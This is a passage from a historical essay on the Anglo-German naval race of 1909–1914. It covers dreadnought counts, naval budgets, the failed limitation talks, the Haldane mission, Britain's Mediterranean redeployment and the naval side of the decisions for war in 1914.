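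McKenna announced in July that the government would build the second four dreadnoughts. By then he relied less on secret German orders to justify them. He said that Germany had begun eleven ships to Britain's eight, and that a country that kept building no more than its rival would lose its superiority within 10 or 15 years. He also pointed to Italy and Austria-Hungary, which had each announced four dreadnoughts. Those ships, which were unrelated to Tirpitz's contracts, would weaken Britain's position in the Mediterranean.

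McKenna promised to have the second four ships ready by March 1912, but none of them was. *Monarch* was a month late and *Conqueror* was not ready until February 1913, but the Germans were further behind, so the delay did no harm. Australia and New Zealand each paid for a battlecruiser in addition to the eight. Between July 1909 and June 1910, Britain laid down ten capital ships and Germany laid down three.

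### Year by year

The table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers together but leaves out *Blücher*. The counts are based on Sondhaus's list of when each ship was laid down and completed. The last two columns give the German total as a percentage of the British total.

| | British in service | British building | German in service | German building | German share, in service | German share, with ships building |
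|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| End of 1907 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| End of 1908 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 90% |
| End of 1909 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| End of 1910 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 50% | 73% |
| End of 1911 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 64% | 74% |
| End of 1912 | 21 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 62% | 68% |
| End of 1913 | 27 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 63% | 65% |
| End of July 1914 | 29 | 13 | 18 | 8 | 62% | 62% |

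(Three dates in the list look like misprints. The table assumes that Britain began *Collingwood* in February 1908 rather than 1907, that Germany began *Kaiser* in December 1909 rather than October 1910, and that it completed *Prinzregent Luitpold* in August 1913 rather than 1912. With the printed dates, no percentage moves by more than about six points.)

Counting both finished and unfinished ships, Germany came closest to Britain at the end of 1908, when it was one ship behind, and then lost ground in almost every year. Counting only ships in service, Germany gained rapidly from 1909 to 1911, as its yards delivered the ships they had begun in 1907 and 1908, and then stopped gaining. In 1911, British newspaper readers could still see the German fleet gaining on the British one every few months, although Britain had already laid down enough ships to end the trend.

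After the ten ships of 1909–10, Britain ordered five a year. Germany ordered four a year until 1911–12, then two, then three. In April 1909 the Admiralty had replaced the two-power standard with a target of a 60 per cent lead over Germany alone, or 16 British ships to every ten German ones. At the end of July 1914 the lead was 61 per cent in completed ships and 62 per cent including those under construction.

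The second four ships of 1909 account for much of that margin. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, Britain would have gone to war with 25 completed dreadnoughts to Germany's 18, a lead of 39 per cent. The Admiralty had wanted the ships by the end of April 1912 because of a forecast that proved mistaken. They made little difference on that date, when Britain had 16 dreadnoughts in service to Germany's nine, because only one of the four had been completed.

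### Which totals for 1914?

Published totals for the start of the war differ, mainly because historians count ships as of different dates. The table in 1914-1918-online, which covers 1914 and 1915, lists 34 completed British ships and 22 German. By Sondhaus's dates, the two navies reached those totals only in March 1915, if war losses are not subtracted. At the end of July 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany had 18.

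The International Encyclopedia of the First World War gives the other common total, 45 British ships to 26 German, for those in service or under construction when war broke out. Sondhaus gives the same German figure but counts 42 British ships. The other three are most likely the dreadnoughts that British yards were building for Turkey and Chile, which Britain took over or bought in the first weeks of the war. Depending on the count, Germany had between 58 and 65 per cent of the British number.

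Skold's ratios of British to German strength look a little better for Germany. British capital ships stood at 200 per cent of the German number in 1910, 147.6 per cent in 1914 and 156.5 per cent in 1915, with an average of about 166 per cent from 1906 to 1915. The 1914 figure puts Germany at 68 per cent of British strength, and Skold writes that Germany was closing the gap. His ratio for that year fits a count of 31 British ships to 21 German. Germany did not have 21 dreadnoughts in service until October 1914, so the figure seems to include ships finished after the fighting started. Germany gained briefly that autumn, when four of its ships joined the fleet within four months, but this was too late to affect anyone's decision to go to war.

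The gap in capital ships narrowed mostly before *Dreadnought*. Skold counts 39 first-rate British ships and eight German ones in 1898, which puts Germany at 21 per cent of the British total. The count for 1904, which follows a different rule and includes unfinished ships, puts Germany at 62 per cent, 15 ships behind. In July 1914, with unfinished ships again included, Germany was still at 62 per cent and was 16 ships behind. Seven years of building dreadnoughts had brought Tirpitz no nearer to his goal of two-thirds, though he was only a few ships short of it.

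Germany gained even less on Britain in other classes of ship. By Skold's figures, the whole British fleet averaged 212 per cent of the German one before 1899 and 204 per cent afterwards. Britain had roughly as many torpedo boats, small destroyers and submarines as Germany in the mid-1890s, and later averaged twice as many. Counts of capital ships also leave out Britain's heavier guns. The historian Hew Strachan, cited by Skold, thinks German battleships were still nearly 50 per cent behind in the weight of shell they could fire at once.

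### Who could pay

Britain could keep up this shipbuilding because it raised taxes. In April 1909 Lloyd George presented the People's Budget, which had to pay for old-age pensions as well as battleships. It raised income tax on large and unearned incomes and doubled inheritance tax rates. It also added a tax on incomes above £5,000, four taxes on land, and duties on motor vehicles and petrol. The richest tenth of the population was to pay three-quarters of the increase.

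The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected the budget in November by 350 votes to 75. The Liberals called an election for January 1910 and lost nearly a hundred seats, but they stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the budget became law that April. Both main parties wanted the ships but disagreed over who should pay for them. In March 1910 McKenna asked for £40.6 million for the navy, according to Hansard (1910), and the Commons approved the estimates by 225 votes to 34.

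British naval estimates rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. Skold calculates that they took 1.2 per cent of national income at the start and slightly more than 2 per cent in 1913. The national debt nevertheless fell from 34 to 28 per cent of national income over the same years.

The German government faced the same problem in the summer of 1909 and failed to solve it. Bülow proposed an inheritance tax to supplement the empire's consumption taxes. The Conservatives, many of them landowners, voted against it in June, and Bülow resigned the next month. The parties willing to vote for ships would not tax their own supporters to pay for them. The empire went on borrowing for its ships, and its debt doubled from £113 million in 1898 to £225 million in 1914. Germany was still not close to bankruptcy, since this debt was about 10 per cent of national income, a much lighter burden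 than Britain's.

The army also had a prior claim on whatever money there was. 1914-1918-online gives the spending for 1913:

| 1913 | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, total | £48.8 million | £23.8 million |
| of which shipbuilding | £17.1 million | £11.4 million |
| Army | £28.3 million | £78.3 million |

Germany spent half as much as Britain on its navy but two-thirds as much on new ships, which helps explain how it kept its dreadnought strength above 60 per cent of Britain's. It had fewer old ships and distant stations to maintain. But it could not easily shift more money into construction, because nearly half of its naval budget already went there, compared with about a third of Britain's.

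Tirpitz saw the difficulty as early as May 1909. Before Britain had confirmed the second four ships, he told the head of the emperor's naval cabinet that the navy should "stick it out" and concentrate on training until relations improved. After 1911 the army's demands grew, and German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent. By Skold's figures, the navy received two-thirds of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, 9 per cent in 1912 and less than 2 per cent in 1913.

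## 1909–1912: Failed talks and the return of British ships to home waters

By 1909 the race was costing both governments more than they wanted to pay, and over the next three years they looked for a way to slow it. Germany offered to slow its building if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war on the Continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality. Meanwhile Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean and began to rely on the French navy there.

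### Offers that stayed in Berlin

In December 1908 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the German ambassador that Britain planned six new capital ships but might build fewer if Germany slowed down. Bülow, who was still chancellor, suggested laying down three ships a year until 1914 and then two a year until 1917. Germany would have built the same 24 ships as under the existing law, only later. Tirpitz called the idea a "humiliation". Over the next year he drew up proposals of his own, and Sondhaus gives their terms:

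| Tirpitz's proposal | New German ships | New British ships | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1909 | 3 a year for ten years | 4 a year for ten years | 33% |
| August 1909 | 9 in 1910–13 | 13 in 1910–13 | 44% |
| September 1909 | 8 in 1910–13 | 12 in 1910–13 | 50% |
| November 1909 | 11 in 1910–14 | 16 in 1910–14 | 45% |

The January proposal would have enlarged the German programme, to 27 ships by 1917 instead of 24. The September proposal looked best for Britain, but it required Britain to cancel the second four ships of 1909 and to count in its total any ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. British ministers regarded those ships as extra insurance and would not bargain over them.

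For much of 1909 Tirpitz was bargaining with his own chancellors, and the British government saw little of this. By late July the Cabinet had received no German proposal for a naval settlement. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who succeeded Bülow as chancellor that month, did not forward Tirpitz's August plan.

In October, Bethmann Hollweg acted without Tirpitz, who was away from Berlin, and offered to postpone two ships. He also proposed that both countries guarantee the existing borders in Europe. The guarantee would have committed Britain to accepting German possession of Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. In November he proposed that each country stay neutral if a third power attacked the other. Grey answered that a coming general election would delay further talks by at least two months. The historian Zara Steiner, whom Sondhaus cites, thinks the Foreign Office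 was glad of the excuse.

Each side had a good reason to want the other to make the first concession. Germany could resume building in any later budget, but no later British government could undo a French defeat in a war that Britain had stayed out of. The fleet was Germany's main bargaining chip, and Britain would have less reason to make concessions in return for a slowdown that had already happened.

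### Why no ratio satisfied both

By November 1909 the two sides' numbers were close. Tirpitz was offering 16 British ships to 11 German ones, and a 60 per cent British lead required between 17 and 18. In 1911, according to Weapons and Warfare, he offered a ratio of 15 to ten when Britain wanted 16 to ten, though he again insisted on counting the ships that the empire paid for.

Churchill gave the Commons one reason why small differences mattered in March 1912, in the speech printed as Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912). He said that the navy could produce 25 to 30 per cent more ships for a date fixed in advance than on a day picked at random. An attacker chooses the date, so Britain had to be strong enough on an average day. If every German ship was ready and the British fleet was in its average state, the ratios would shrink as follows:

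| Agreed ratio | British ships per ten German, on paper | British ships per ten German, on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 4:3 | 13.3 | 10.3 to 10.7 |
| 3:2 | 15 | 11.5 to 12 |
| 16:10 | 16 | 12.3 to 12.8 |

Tirpitz's first offer would have given Britain little more than equality on such a day.

Churchill also refused to treat a 60 per cent margin as permanent. He thought it was enough for now because Britain had so many good pre-dreadnoughts. In a war, the newest ships on both sides might destroy one another early and leave the older ones to decide the outcome. As he put it, "When the Ace is out, the King is the best card." As the old ships lost their value, Britain would need a larger lead in new ones. A treaty that fixed the ratio at 16 to 10 would therefore have looked inadequate to the Admiralty within a few years.

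The larger obstacle was Germany's purpose in building the fleet. In *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (1911), Vice Admiral Eduard von Capelle, a colleague of Tirpitz, wrote that naval policy would achieve its first major success if it produced an alliance with Britain on fully equal terms, but would be a "fiasco" if Britain took the lion's share. Churchill took the opposite position in March 1913, when, according to the Spectator, he said that Britain could never let another navy come close enough to restrict its policy by naval pressure, and that such a situation "would unquestionably lead to war". Germany wanted a fleet strong enough to influence British policy, and Britain would not accept one at any ratio. *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) describes a similar conflict of aims, in which British leaders wanted to remove the naval threat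 and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet.

Tirpitz could block a compromise because the emperor supported him. The International Encyclopedia of the First World War describes his position as a veto, which he used against successive chancellors and most of the civilians who made foreign policy. He was especially determined to protect the automatic replacement of old ships. When the ambassador in London suggested in 1909 that Germany might reassure Britain by keeping its battleships for 25 years instead of 20, Tirpitz refused because this would have opened a gap in the building schedule from 1918 to 1923. Bethmann Hollweg bypassed him in October 1909, but Britain still rejected the political terms, so Tirpitz's veto was not the only obstacle.

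### Letting the attachés look

In March 1909, at the height of the naval scare, Grey proposed that each country's naval attaché inspect the capital ships the other was building. The British could then have checked how many German ships were on the slips and how far along they were, instead of guessing from purchases of nickel. Germany refused. Sondhaus says Tirpitz did not mind revealing the number of ships but wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs. An attaché could hardly count the hulls without seeing how big they were, so inspections to measure the fleet gap would also have exposed part of the design gap.

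The two governments kept discussing a milder version, an exchange of information. Captain Hugh Watson, who became attaché in Berlin in August 1910, recommended it to all the senior officers and officials he met (Seligmann, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, 2024). In April 1911 McKenna announced that both countries had agreed to it in principle, according to the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911). The following January Churchill advised Grey to wait until after the German elections before replying to Berlin's latest proposal. On 1 April 1912, three years after Grey had first raised the subject, Churchill said that negotiations were still in progress (Hansard, 1912).

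Keefer (2011) argues in *Great Britain and naval arms control* that inspection was quite practical. Warships took years to build and were easy to see, and visits by attachés were already a normal part of diplomacy. He concludes that a lack of legal precedents cannot explain the failure to end the race. Regular inspection might well have prevented another scare like the one in 1909, but it would not have limited how many ships either side built.

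### The Haldane mission and the law of 1912

In the summer of 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, in Morocco, to press France for colonial concessions, and Britain supported France. The crisis ended without war, but it angered the German public, and Tirpitz used that anger to prepare another navy bill. Albert Ballin, the head of a Hamburg shipping line, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a British banker, then arranged for Lord Haldane, the British war minister, to visit Berlin in February 1912. Haldane met Bethmann Hollweg, Tirpitz and the emperor. Wilhelm believed that fear of his fleet had made Britain willing to negotiate, so he had little reason to stop building it.

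The German government first asked for a treaty committing each country to "at least a benevolent neutrality" if the other went to war. Britain offered instead to promise not to make an unprovoked attack on Germany or join any combination that aimed at one. This wording comes from a semi-official German newspaper of July 1915, as reported in a cable in Papers Past. The newspaper had a wartime interest in making Britain look stubborn. The two formulas differed most over a German attack on France, in which Britain could still help France under its own formula but not under the German one.

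Bethmann Hollweg later agreed that neutrality should depend on which side was the aggressor, but Britain still refused. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* criticises London for never firmly assuring Germany that it would stay out of a French war of revenge. The criticism has some force, though the British formula did rule out an unprovoked attack. Under such terms, Britain would have had to decide who started a war before it could help anyone, and countries going to war usually blame each other.

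Grey also had a naval reason for staying free to support France. Geoffrey Miller's *The Millstone*, a study of British policy in the Mediterranean, quotes Grey's warning of July 1911 that Germany would dominate Europe if France fell under its control. The First Lord, Grey said, might then report one day that "instead of building against two powers we had to build against six". If Grey was right, promising neutrality in return for Germany building a few fewer ships could have forced Britain to build many more later.

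The Reichstag passed the new law in May 1912. It added three battleships, bringing the planned total to 61 capital ships, and provided crews to keep a third battleship squadron ready for war at all times.

Churchill had announced the British reply in March, before he knew exactly how many ships Germany would add. He rejected a demand for two British ships to every German one and kept the 60 per cent standard for the programme Germany already had. But Britain would lay down two ships for each one that Germany added to it:

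| Ships added to the German programme | German ships begun, 1912–17 | British ships begun, 1912–17 | German share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 21 | 57% |
| Two | 14 | 25 | 56% |
| Three | 15 | 27 | 56% |

Germany would therefore pay for three more battleships and end up slightly weaker in comparison with Britain. (Even the first line gives Britain more than 60 per cent. Churchill called it the least that would maintain the standard.)

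Churchill promised that if Germany built fewer ships, Britain would too. He proposed what became known as a "naval holiday", which would not require a treaty. Germany was likely to begin three capital ships in 1913, and Britain would then need five. If Germany built none that year, Britain would build none either. Germany would save £6–7 million and prevent five British ships from being built, which Churchill said was more than he expected the German navy to achieve in a brilliant battle.

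The International Encyclopedia of the First World War dismisses such talk as propaganda. Churchill risked little by making the offer, but the terms were fair to Germany. If Germany had begun three more ships in 1913 and Britain five, the German total, counting unfinished ships, would have slipped from 68 to 67 per cent of the British total. Churchill made the same case in private. The International Churchill Society (2015) quotes him as telling the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that trust could make little headway while Germany had "a continually booming naval policy". However, the holiday would have interrupted the automatic building schedule that Tirpitz had spent fourteen years constructing, and left shipyards and armour works in both countries short of orders.

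### Battleships from Malta and Gibraltar

New ships would take years to build, and Churchill also needed more battleships that could fight at once. In March 1912 Britain had 22 in home waters in full commission, with complete crews on board. He expected Germany to have 25 within a few years, plus four more that it could use without mobilising.

He planned to close this gap mainly by moving ships and manning more of those Britain already had. The six battleships of the Atlantic Fleet would move from Gibraltar to home ports. The six in the Mediterranean would move from Malta to Gibraltar, from which they could sail to home waters or back into the Mediterranean. With more crews and new ships, the main fleet would grow to 33 battleships in full commission, including those at Gibraltar. Another 16 would have half their crews on board and half at training schools and barracks ashore.

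Churchill expected Britain to have 57 battleships to Germany's 38, counting every one that either country could mobilise. This was exactly the 3:2 ratio that Tirpitz had wanted since 1900. Churchill admitted that this ratio would not be enough if only numbers mattered, but he relied on British ships being better than German ones, especially among the older ships.

The move left Britain weaker in the Mediterranean, through which its shipping reached Egypt and India. McKenna, now home secretary after exchanging offices with Churchill, said he would rather pay for more ships and men than be "driven by our weakness into dependence on an alliance". Churchill replied that the old battleships at Malta would soon be useless anyway, because Italy and Austria-Hungary were completing dreadnoughts. That summer the government settled on a one-power standard for the Mediterranean, which required the British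 force there to match the strongest local navy other than France's.

German building was the main reason for bringing the ships home. Churchill told Grey that he was considering the move "in order to meet the new German squadron". But even without Germany's 1912 law, the Italian and Austrian dreadnoughts would have forced Britain to either strengthen the Malta fleet or withdraw it.

### The ententes before the naval scare

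Leaving the French out of the one-power standard made sense only because Britain no longer expected to fight them. Under the Entente Cordiale of April 1904, France stopped obstructing British control of Egypt, and Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco. They also settled disputes over Newfoundland fishing rights, West African borders and Siam. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official who deeply distrusted German policy, still described the agreement in his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) as an effort to settle differences that had caused "perpetual friction". Krause (2026) writes in *The Origins of the Anglo-French Military and Naval Conversations* that the British had generally approved of it as a harmless act of goodwill and had not expected it to draw them into France's quarrel with Germany.

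The August 1907 agreement with Russia dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, the lands between the Russian Empire and British India. Neither text mentioned battleships.

Historians disagree about how far the German fleet caused these agreements. Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, describes an established view that the fleet at Britain's "own front door" forced Britain to give up its isolation and make friends with its old rivals. Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, followed by Niall Ferguson and John Charmley, argue that Britain settled with France and Russia mainly to protect the empire, above all India. Rose gives most weight to Britain's own choices and thinks its leaders saw the imperial and continental dangers as connected. He also criticises historians who study policy towards only Germany or only Russia.

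Ministers had noticed the German fleet by 1904, and it probably made a settlement with France more welcome. But the imperial explanation is stronger for both agreements because it fits what the governments exchanged.

Grey allowed the first military talks with France because he was worried about a French defeat on land and the loss of French friendship, not about British naval strength. In January 1906, during the Moroccan crisis, the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, asked whether Britain would support France by force. Grey gave no promise, but he let the two armies' staffs plan together, on condition that this committed neither government, and he did not tell the full Cabinet. In the same month he wrote that Britain was "more supreme at sea than we have ever been".

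### The naval arrangement with France

The German fleet had much more influence on what the friendship became. As German building accelerated, British naval planners proposed from 1907 that France look after the Mediterranean while Britain fought in northern waters. Fisher suggested this to the French in 1908, when the navies held talks, but they eventually declined responsibility for the whole sea. In 1911, more confident after successful manoeuvres, the French asked for it. That October they ordered two of their three battle squadrons to Toulon, on the Mediterranean coast. In 1912 they decided to send the third, six obsolete battleships from Brest, and leave torpedo craft to defend their northern and Atlantic coasts.

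The British and French fleet movements complemented each other, and each government wanted to define what they meant. A British draft agreement of 1912 stated that both countries had placed their fleets "independently", each for its own interests. Cambon objected that France had concentrated in the south because of the talks with Britain, which was at best half true. The historian Samuel Williamson, whom *The Millstone* cites, traces the original French decision to the navy's council in 1906, before the naval talks began. France could not be strong in two seas, and its army needed to bring troops safely from North Africa. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, conceded that the latest move was "quite spontaneous", but added that France would not have made it without expecting British help against an unprovoked attack.

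Churchill insisted that Britain must remain free to choose, but he saw that its fleet movements could take that freedom away. He warned that if France could say it had left its northern coast undefended on British advice, the argument would probably be decisive whatever the written agreement said. He thought Britain already had "the obligations of an alliance without its advantages".

Grey and Cambon exchanged letters on 22 and 23 November 1912. They acknowledged that British and French naval and military experts had consulted, and stated that this did not bind either government to fight. If either government feared an unprovoked attack or a threat to the general peace, it would discuss with the other whether to act together. The final text left out the statement that each country had placed its fleet independently, and this omission made it harder for Britain to deny an obligation in August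 1914.

The claim that the German fleet drove Britain towards France is therefore largely wrong about 1904 but largely right about 1912. Without the growing German fleet, Britain could have kept a modern squadron in the Mediterranean and would have needed French ships much less. The German challenge also made France's survival more important to Britain, since a Germany that had beaten France could spend more on its navy. But the earlier friendship with France was itself one reason Grey refused the neutrality treaty in 1909 and 1912, and without that treaty Bethmann Hollweg had nothing to offer the emperor in return for fewer ships.

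## 1912–1914: What part the fleets played in the decisions for war

The war of 1914 began with a quarrel far from the North Sea. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Two days later Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany then declared war on Russia and France and invaded neutral Belgium, and on 4 August Britain declared war on Germany.

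None of these steps began as a dispute about ships, but the naval race could still have made Germany readier to risk a war or drawn in countries that would otherwise have stayed out.

### The meeting of 8 December 1912

In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Austria-Hungary threatened to intervene against Serbia. Wilhelm thought a continental war was close. *War postponed* (Röhl, 2014) quotes Wilhelm's order of 21 November that the ambassadors in Paris and London find out whether France would definitely go along with Russia and which side Britain would take. Haldane then told Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, and that Britain could not tolerate a disturbance of the European balance of power.

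On Sunday 8 December Emperor Wilhelm called in Tirpitz, Vice-Admiral August von Heeringen of the naval staff, and Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff. Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of Wilhelm's naval cabinet, also attended. According to Müller's diary account in *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Wilhelm welcomed the British message because it made matters clear. He wanted Austria-Hungary to deal firmly with the Serbs, and thought Germany would have to fight if Russia supported them. He also wanted the fleet to prepare for war with Britain, in which it would use submarines against troop transports and lay mines as far as the Thames.

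Moltke called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to delay it by a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, did not attend the meeting, and Müller wrote to him that afternoon about influencing the press. Müller judged that the meeting had produced "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not concluded that Germany should provoke it with an ultimatum to Russia or France.

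Churchill pointed out, in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Churchill and The World Crisis*, that the widened Kiel Canal opened to dreadnoughts in June 1914. This was a year and a half after the December 1912 meeting. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders planned a war of aggression from the time of that meeting, citing the army increases and nationalist press campaign that followed. William Mulligan's survey of the debate in 1914-1918-online reports that historians still disagree about how to interpret the meeting.

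The dates are consistent with a plan for war but are weak evidence of one. The Ottoman defeat had strengthened Serbia and weakened Austria-Hungary's position, which gave the army other reasons to want more men. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg advised Vienna against attacking Serbia, which would have been odd if Berlin wanted a war. The diary is better evidence about the navy's influence. Tirpitz argued for waiting, and the general who wanted to fight did not think the fleet was worth waiting for.

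### The race on land

Moltke's main worry was the size of the French and Russian armies. 1914-1918-online gives these figures:

| | Peacetime soldiers, 1911 | Peacetime soldiers, 1914 | Army spending, 1911 | Army spending, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 612,557 | 811,000 | £46.9 million | £78.3 million |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,017 | 494,000 | £22.4 million | £34.4 million |
| France | 593,556 | 850,000 | £40.5 million | £44.2 million |
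| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) | £58.1 million | £75.8 million |

In 1911 France and Russia together spent 42 per cent more on their armies than Germany and Austria-Hungary did. By 1913 Germany had cut the difference to 6 per cent, partly by taxing wealth at national level for the first time. Churchill put the yield of this special levy at £50 million.

France answered Germany's lead in numbers in 1913 by keeping conscripts for three years instead of two, which gave it the larger peacetime army. In June 1914 Russia adopted the Great Programme, which would raise its army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. The programme would also give Russia 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with the 6,004 Germany had in 1914. If Germany and Austria-Hungary had stayed at their 1914 strength, their combined peacetime armies would have fallen from 61 per cent of the French and Russian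 total to 48 per cent in three years.

Germany was in much the same position on land as Britain was at sea. It believed it had the best army in Europe and expected a rival to overtake it. But while Britain could outbuild Germany, Germany could not keep pace with Russia. Moltke wanted the army to call up every fit man, which the law already allowed. By May 1914 it was clear that the Reichstag would not pay for this, since the left refused more taxes on consumption and the right resented the new taxes on wealth. A leading power that can restore its margin by spending has little need of a preventive war, but Moltke thought Germany no longer had that choice.

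### What German leaders said in 1914

In May 1914 Moltke met Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart. Mental Floss quotes him as telling Conrad that people in Berlin unfortunately expected Britain to declare neutrality, which it would never do. A week later he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign minister, that Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it could still more or less succeed. Early in June he repeated that war would be better sooner than later. During the July crisis the Saxon military attaché in Berlin reported him as saying that Germany would never again find a situation so favourable, with France and Russia still expanding their armies.

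Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that it had been "in a way" a preventive war, because the soldiers had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Such recollections can be self-serving, since they let a chancellor blame his generals, but the attaché's reports, written at the time, agree with them. All these statements concern armies, above all Russia's.

German admirals were also pessimistic. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that the whole fleet policy would be "in vain" because of Britain's lead and the shift of money to the army. His biographer Patrick Kelly, quoted in 1914-1918-online, detects a fatalistic thought that Germany might have to gamble on war. In May 1914 Capelle wrote that British superiority and the prospect of a distant blockade forced the navy more than ever to "throw all upon the offensive".

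In his 1914-1918-online article, the historian Eric Dorn Brose interprets Capelle's remark as a reference to a desperate gamble. That may be right, but Capelle could equally have been discussing how the navy should fight once a war had begun. Neither remark shows the navy pressing for war, and there is little sign that the men who made the decision in July consulted it. The hopeless state of the race may have had a smaller effect, since Tirpitz had wanted more time in 1912 but by 1914 could no longer expect it to help him.

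Germany's allies also had a naval reason to fight early. In 1913 the Italian and Austro-Hungarian staffs planned a joint campaign to defeat the French and British in the Mediterranean, stop French troops from crossing from North Africa, and land Italian divisions in southern France. They expected to win in 1914 or 1915 but no later, because France would complete its dreadnoughts between mid-1915 and 1917. By Brose's figures, they would have had 33 large ships, mostly older ones, against 24. The plan depended on Italian politicians, who declared neutrality when war came.

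Naval diplomacy alarmed Berlin more directly. In the spring of 1914 Britain agreed to technical naval talks with Russia, and German officials heard about them. *1914 July 9*, a post on a First World War forum (BottsGreys, 2004), reproduces Grey's record of a conversation in which Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, repeated that people in Germany feared an Anglo-Russian naval convention directed against them. Grey conceded that there had been some military and naval conversations since 1906 but said that the governments' hands remained free. Russia did not yet have a dreadnought in service, so the talks could add little to British strength at sea, but they gave Germans who believed in encirclement some new evidence for it.

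### The British Cabinet, 24 July to 4 August

In London the naval race had become less urgent. The introduction to the July 1914 volume of Foreign Office papers in *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (ed. Gooch and Temperley, 1926) describes a summer with few open disputes. Britain and Germany had initialled an agreement about the Baghdad railway and were settling the last details. The government's greatest concern was Russia, whose consuls in Persia were causing serious British complaints.

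Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. The next day Crowe, by now a senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote a minute on what would follow if war came and Britain stood aside. If Germany and Austria-Hungary won, France would be crushed, its fleet would be gone, Germany would hold the far shore of the Channel, and Britain would have no friends. If France and Russia won, they would have no reason to respect British interests in India and the Mediterranean. The German fleet matters only in the first case, and even there most of the danger comes from what the German army would have conquered.

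Crowe sent Grey a longer and more emotional memorandum at the end of the month. According to the introduction in Gooch and Temperley, Grey substantially agreed with it but could not act on it because the Cabinet and the country were divided. In the last chapter of *The Millstone* (published on the Flamborough Manor website), Geoffrey Miller thinks that historians have consistently overstated Crowe's influence and that Grey controlled his officials. Crowe's minute clearly states the case for war but does not prove why ministers accepted it.

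On 28 July 1914, before the Cabinet had decided anything, the Admiralty ordered the First Fleet to leave Portland the next day for Scapa Flow, an anchorage in the Orkney Islands, and to keep its destination secret. History Weblog's *Britain Prepares for World War I* (2019) reprints the order along with Churchill's explanation that he told only Asquith, the prime minister, beforehand. From Scapa the fleet could close the northern exit of the North Sea, but the move did not force any government to act, because ships could wait at anchor for weeks. The German army's mobilisation plans, by contrast, led almost at once to an invasion. For that reason the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, in a study published during the Second World War, held the planners ultimately responsible for the war.

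Miller reports in *Superior Force* that on 29 July the Cabinet decided to treat a violation of Belgian neutrality as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation. It authorised Grey to tell the French and German ambassadors that Britain could not yet promise either to stand aside or to join in. Grey went further in private and warned Lichnowsky that Britain might not be able to stay out if France was drawn in. When the warning reached Berlin that night, Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation. He had been willing to risk a European war but was much less willing to fight Britain as well. By then Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, and Russia's general mobilisation came the next day.

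Some people thought at the time that a firmer British threat would prevent war. Young's *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis* describes the strong pressure from Russia and France for Britain to declare that it would fight beside them. Poincaré, the French president, told the British ambassador on 30 July that there would be no war if Britain made such an announcement. It might have deterred Bethmann Hollweg, but it is more doubtful that it would have deterred Moltke, who already expected Britain to fight and wanted war anyway. An early promise might also have encouraged Russia.

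On 1 August the Cabinet still seemed unlikely to intervene, but it changed its mind over the following day. Ministers authorised Grey to promise Cambon, the French ambassador, that if the German fleet came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack French coasts or shipping, the British fleet would protect them. Since the arrangement of 1912, France had kept its battleships in the Mediterranean and had little in the north to stop such an attack.

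Asquith set out his position that day in six points, which appear in From the Heart of Europe's *Asquith's notes, 2 August 1914*. He wrote that Britain had no obligation to give France or Russia military or naval help, and that sending an army to France was out of the question for the moment. But Britain could not forget its long friendship with France, and it was against British interests for France to be wiped out as a great power. Britain also had obligations to Belgium and could not allow Germany to use the Channel as a hostile base. Only the point about the Channel directly concerned German ships. Miller prints a government statement from the same day, which adds that the friendship with France and the interest in its survival did not yet require Britain to intervene actively by sea or land.

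The naval pledge was useful to a divided Cabinet. Ministers who would not have voted to send soldiers to France could accept a promise to keep the German fleet out of the Channel, and having accepted it, they were no longer neutral. John Burns, the president of the Board of Trade, saw this and resigned. Asquith had a letter from Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, offering support for any measures to help France and Russia. Liberals who opposed war therefore knew that if they brought the government down, a more warlike one would probably replace it.

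But the pledge was not enough to bring Britain into the war. Before Grey spoke in the Commons on 3 August, he learned that Germany would agree not to attack the northern coast of France if Britain stayed neutral. He told the House that the offer was far too narrow. If the Channel had been Britain's real reason for war, the offer would have removed it.

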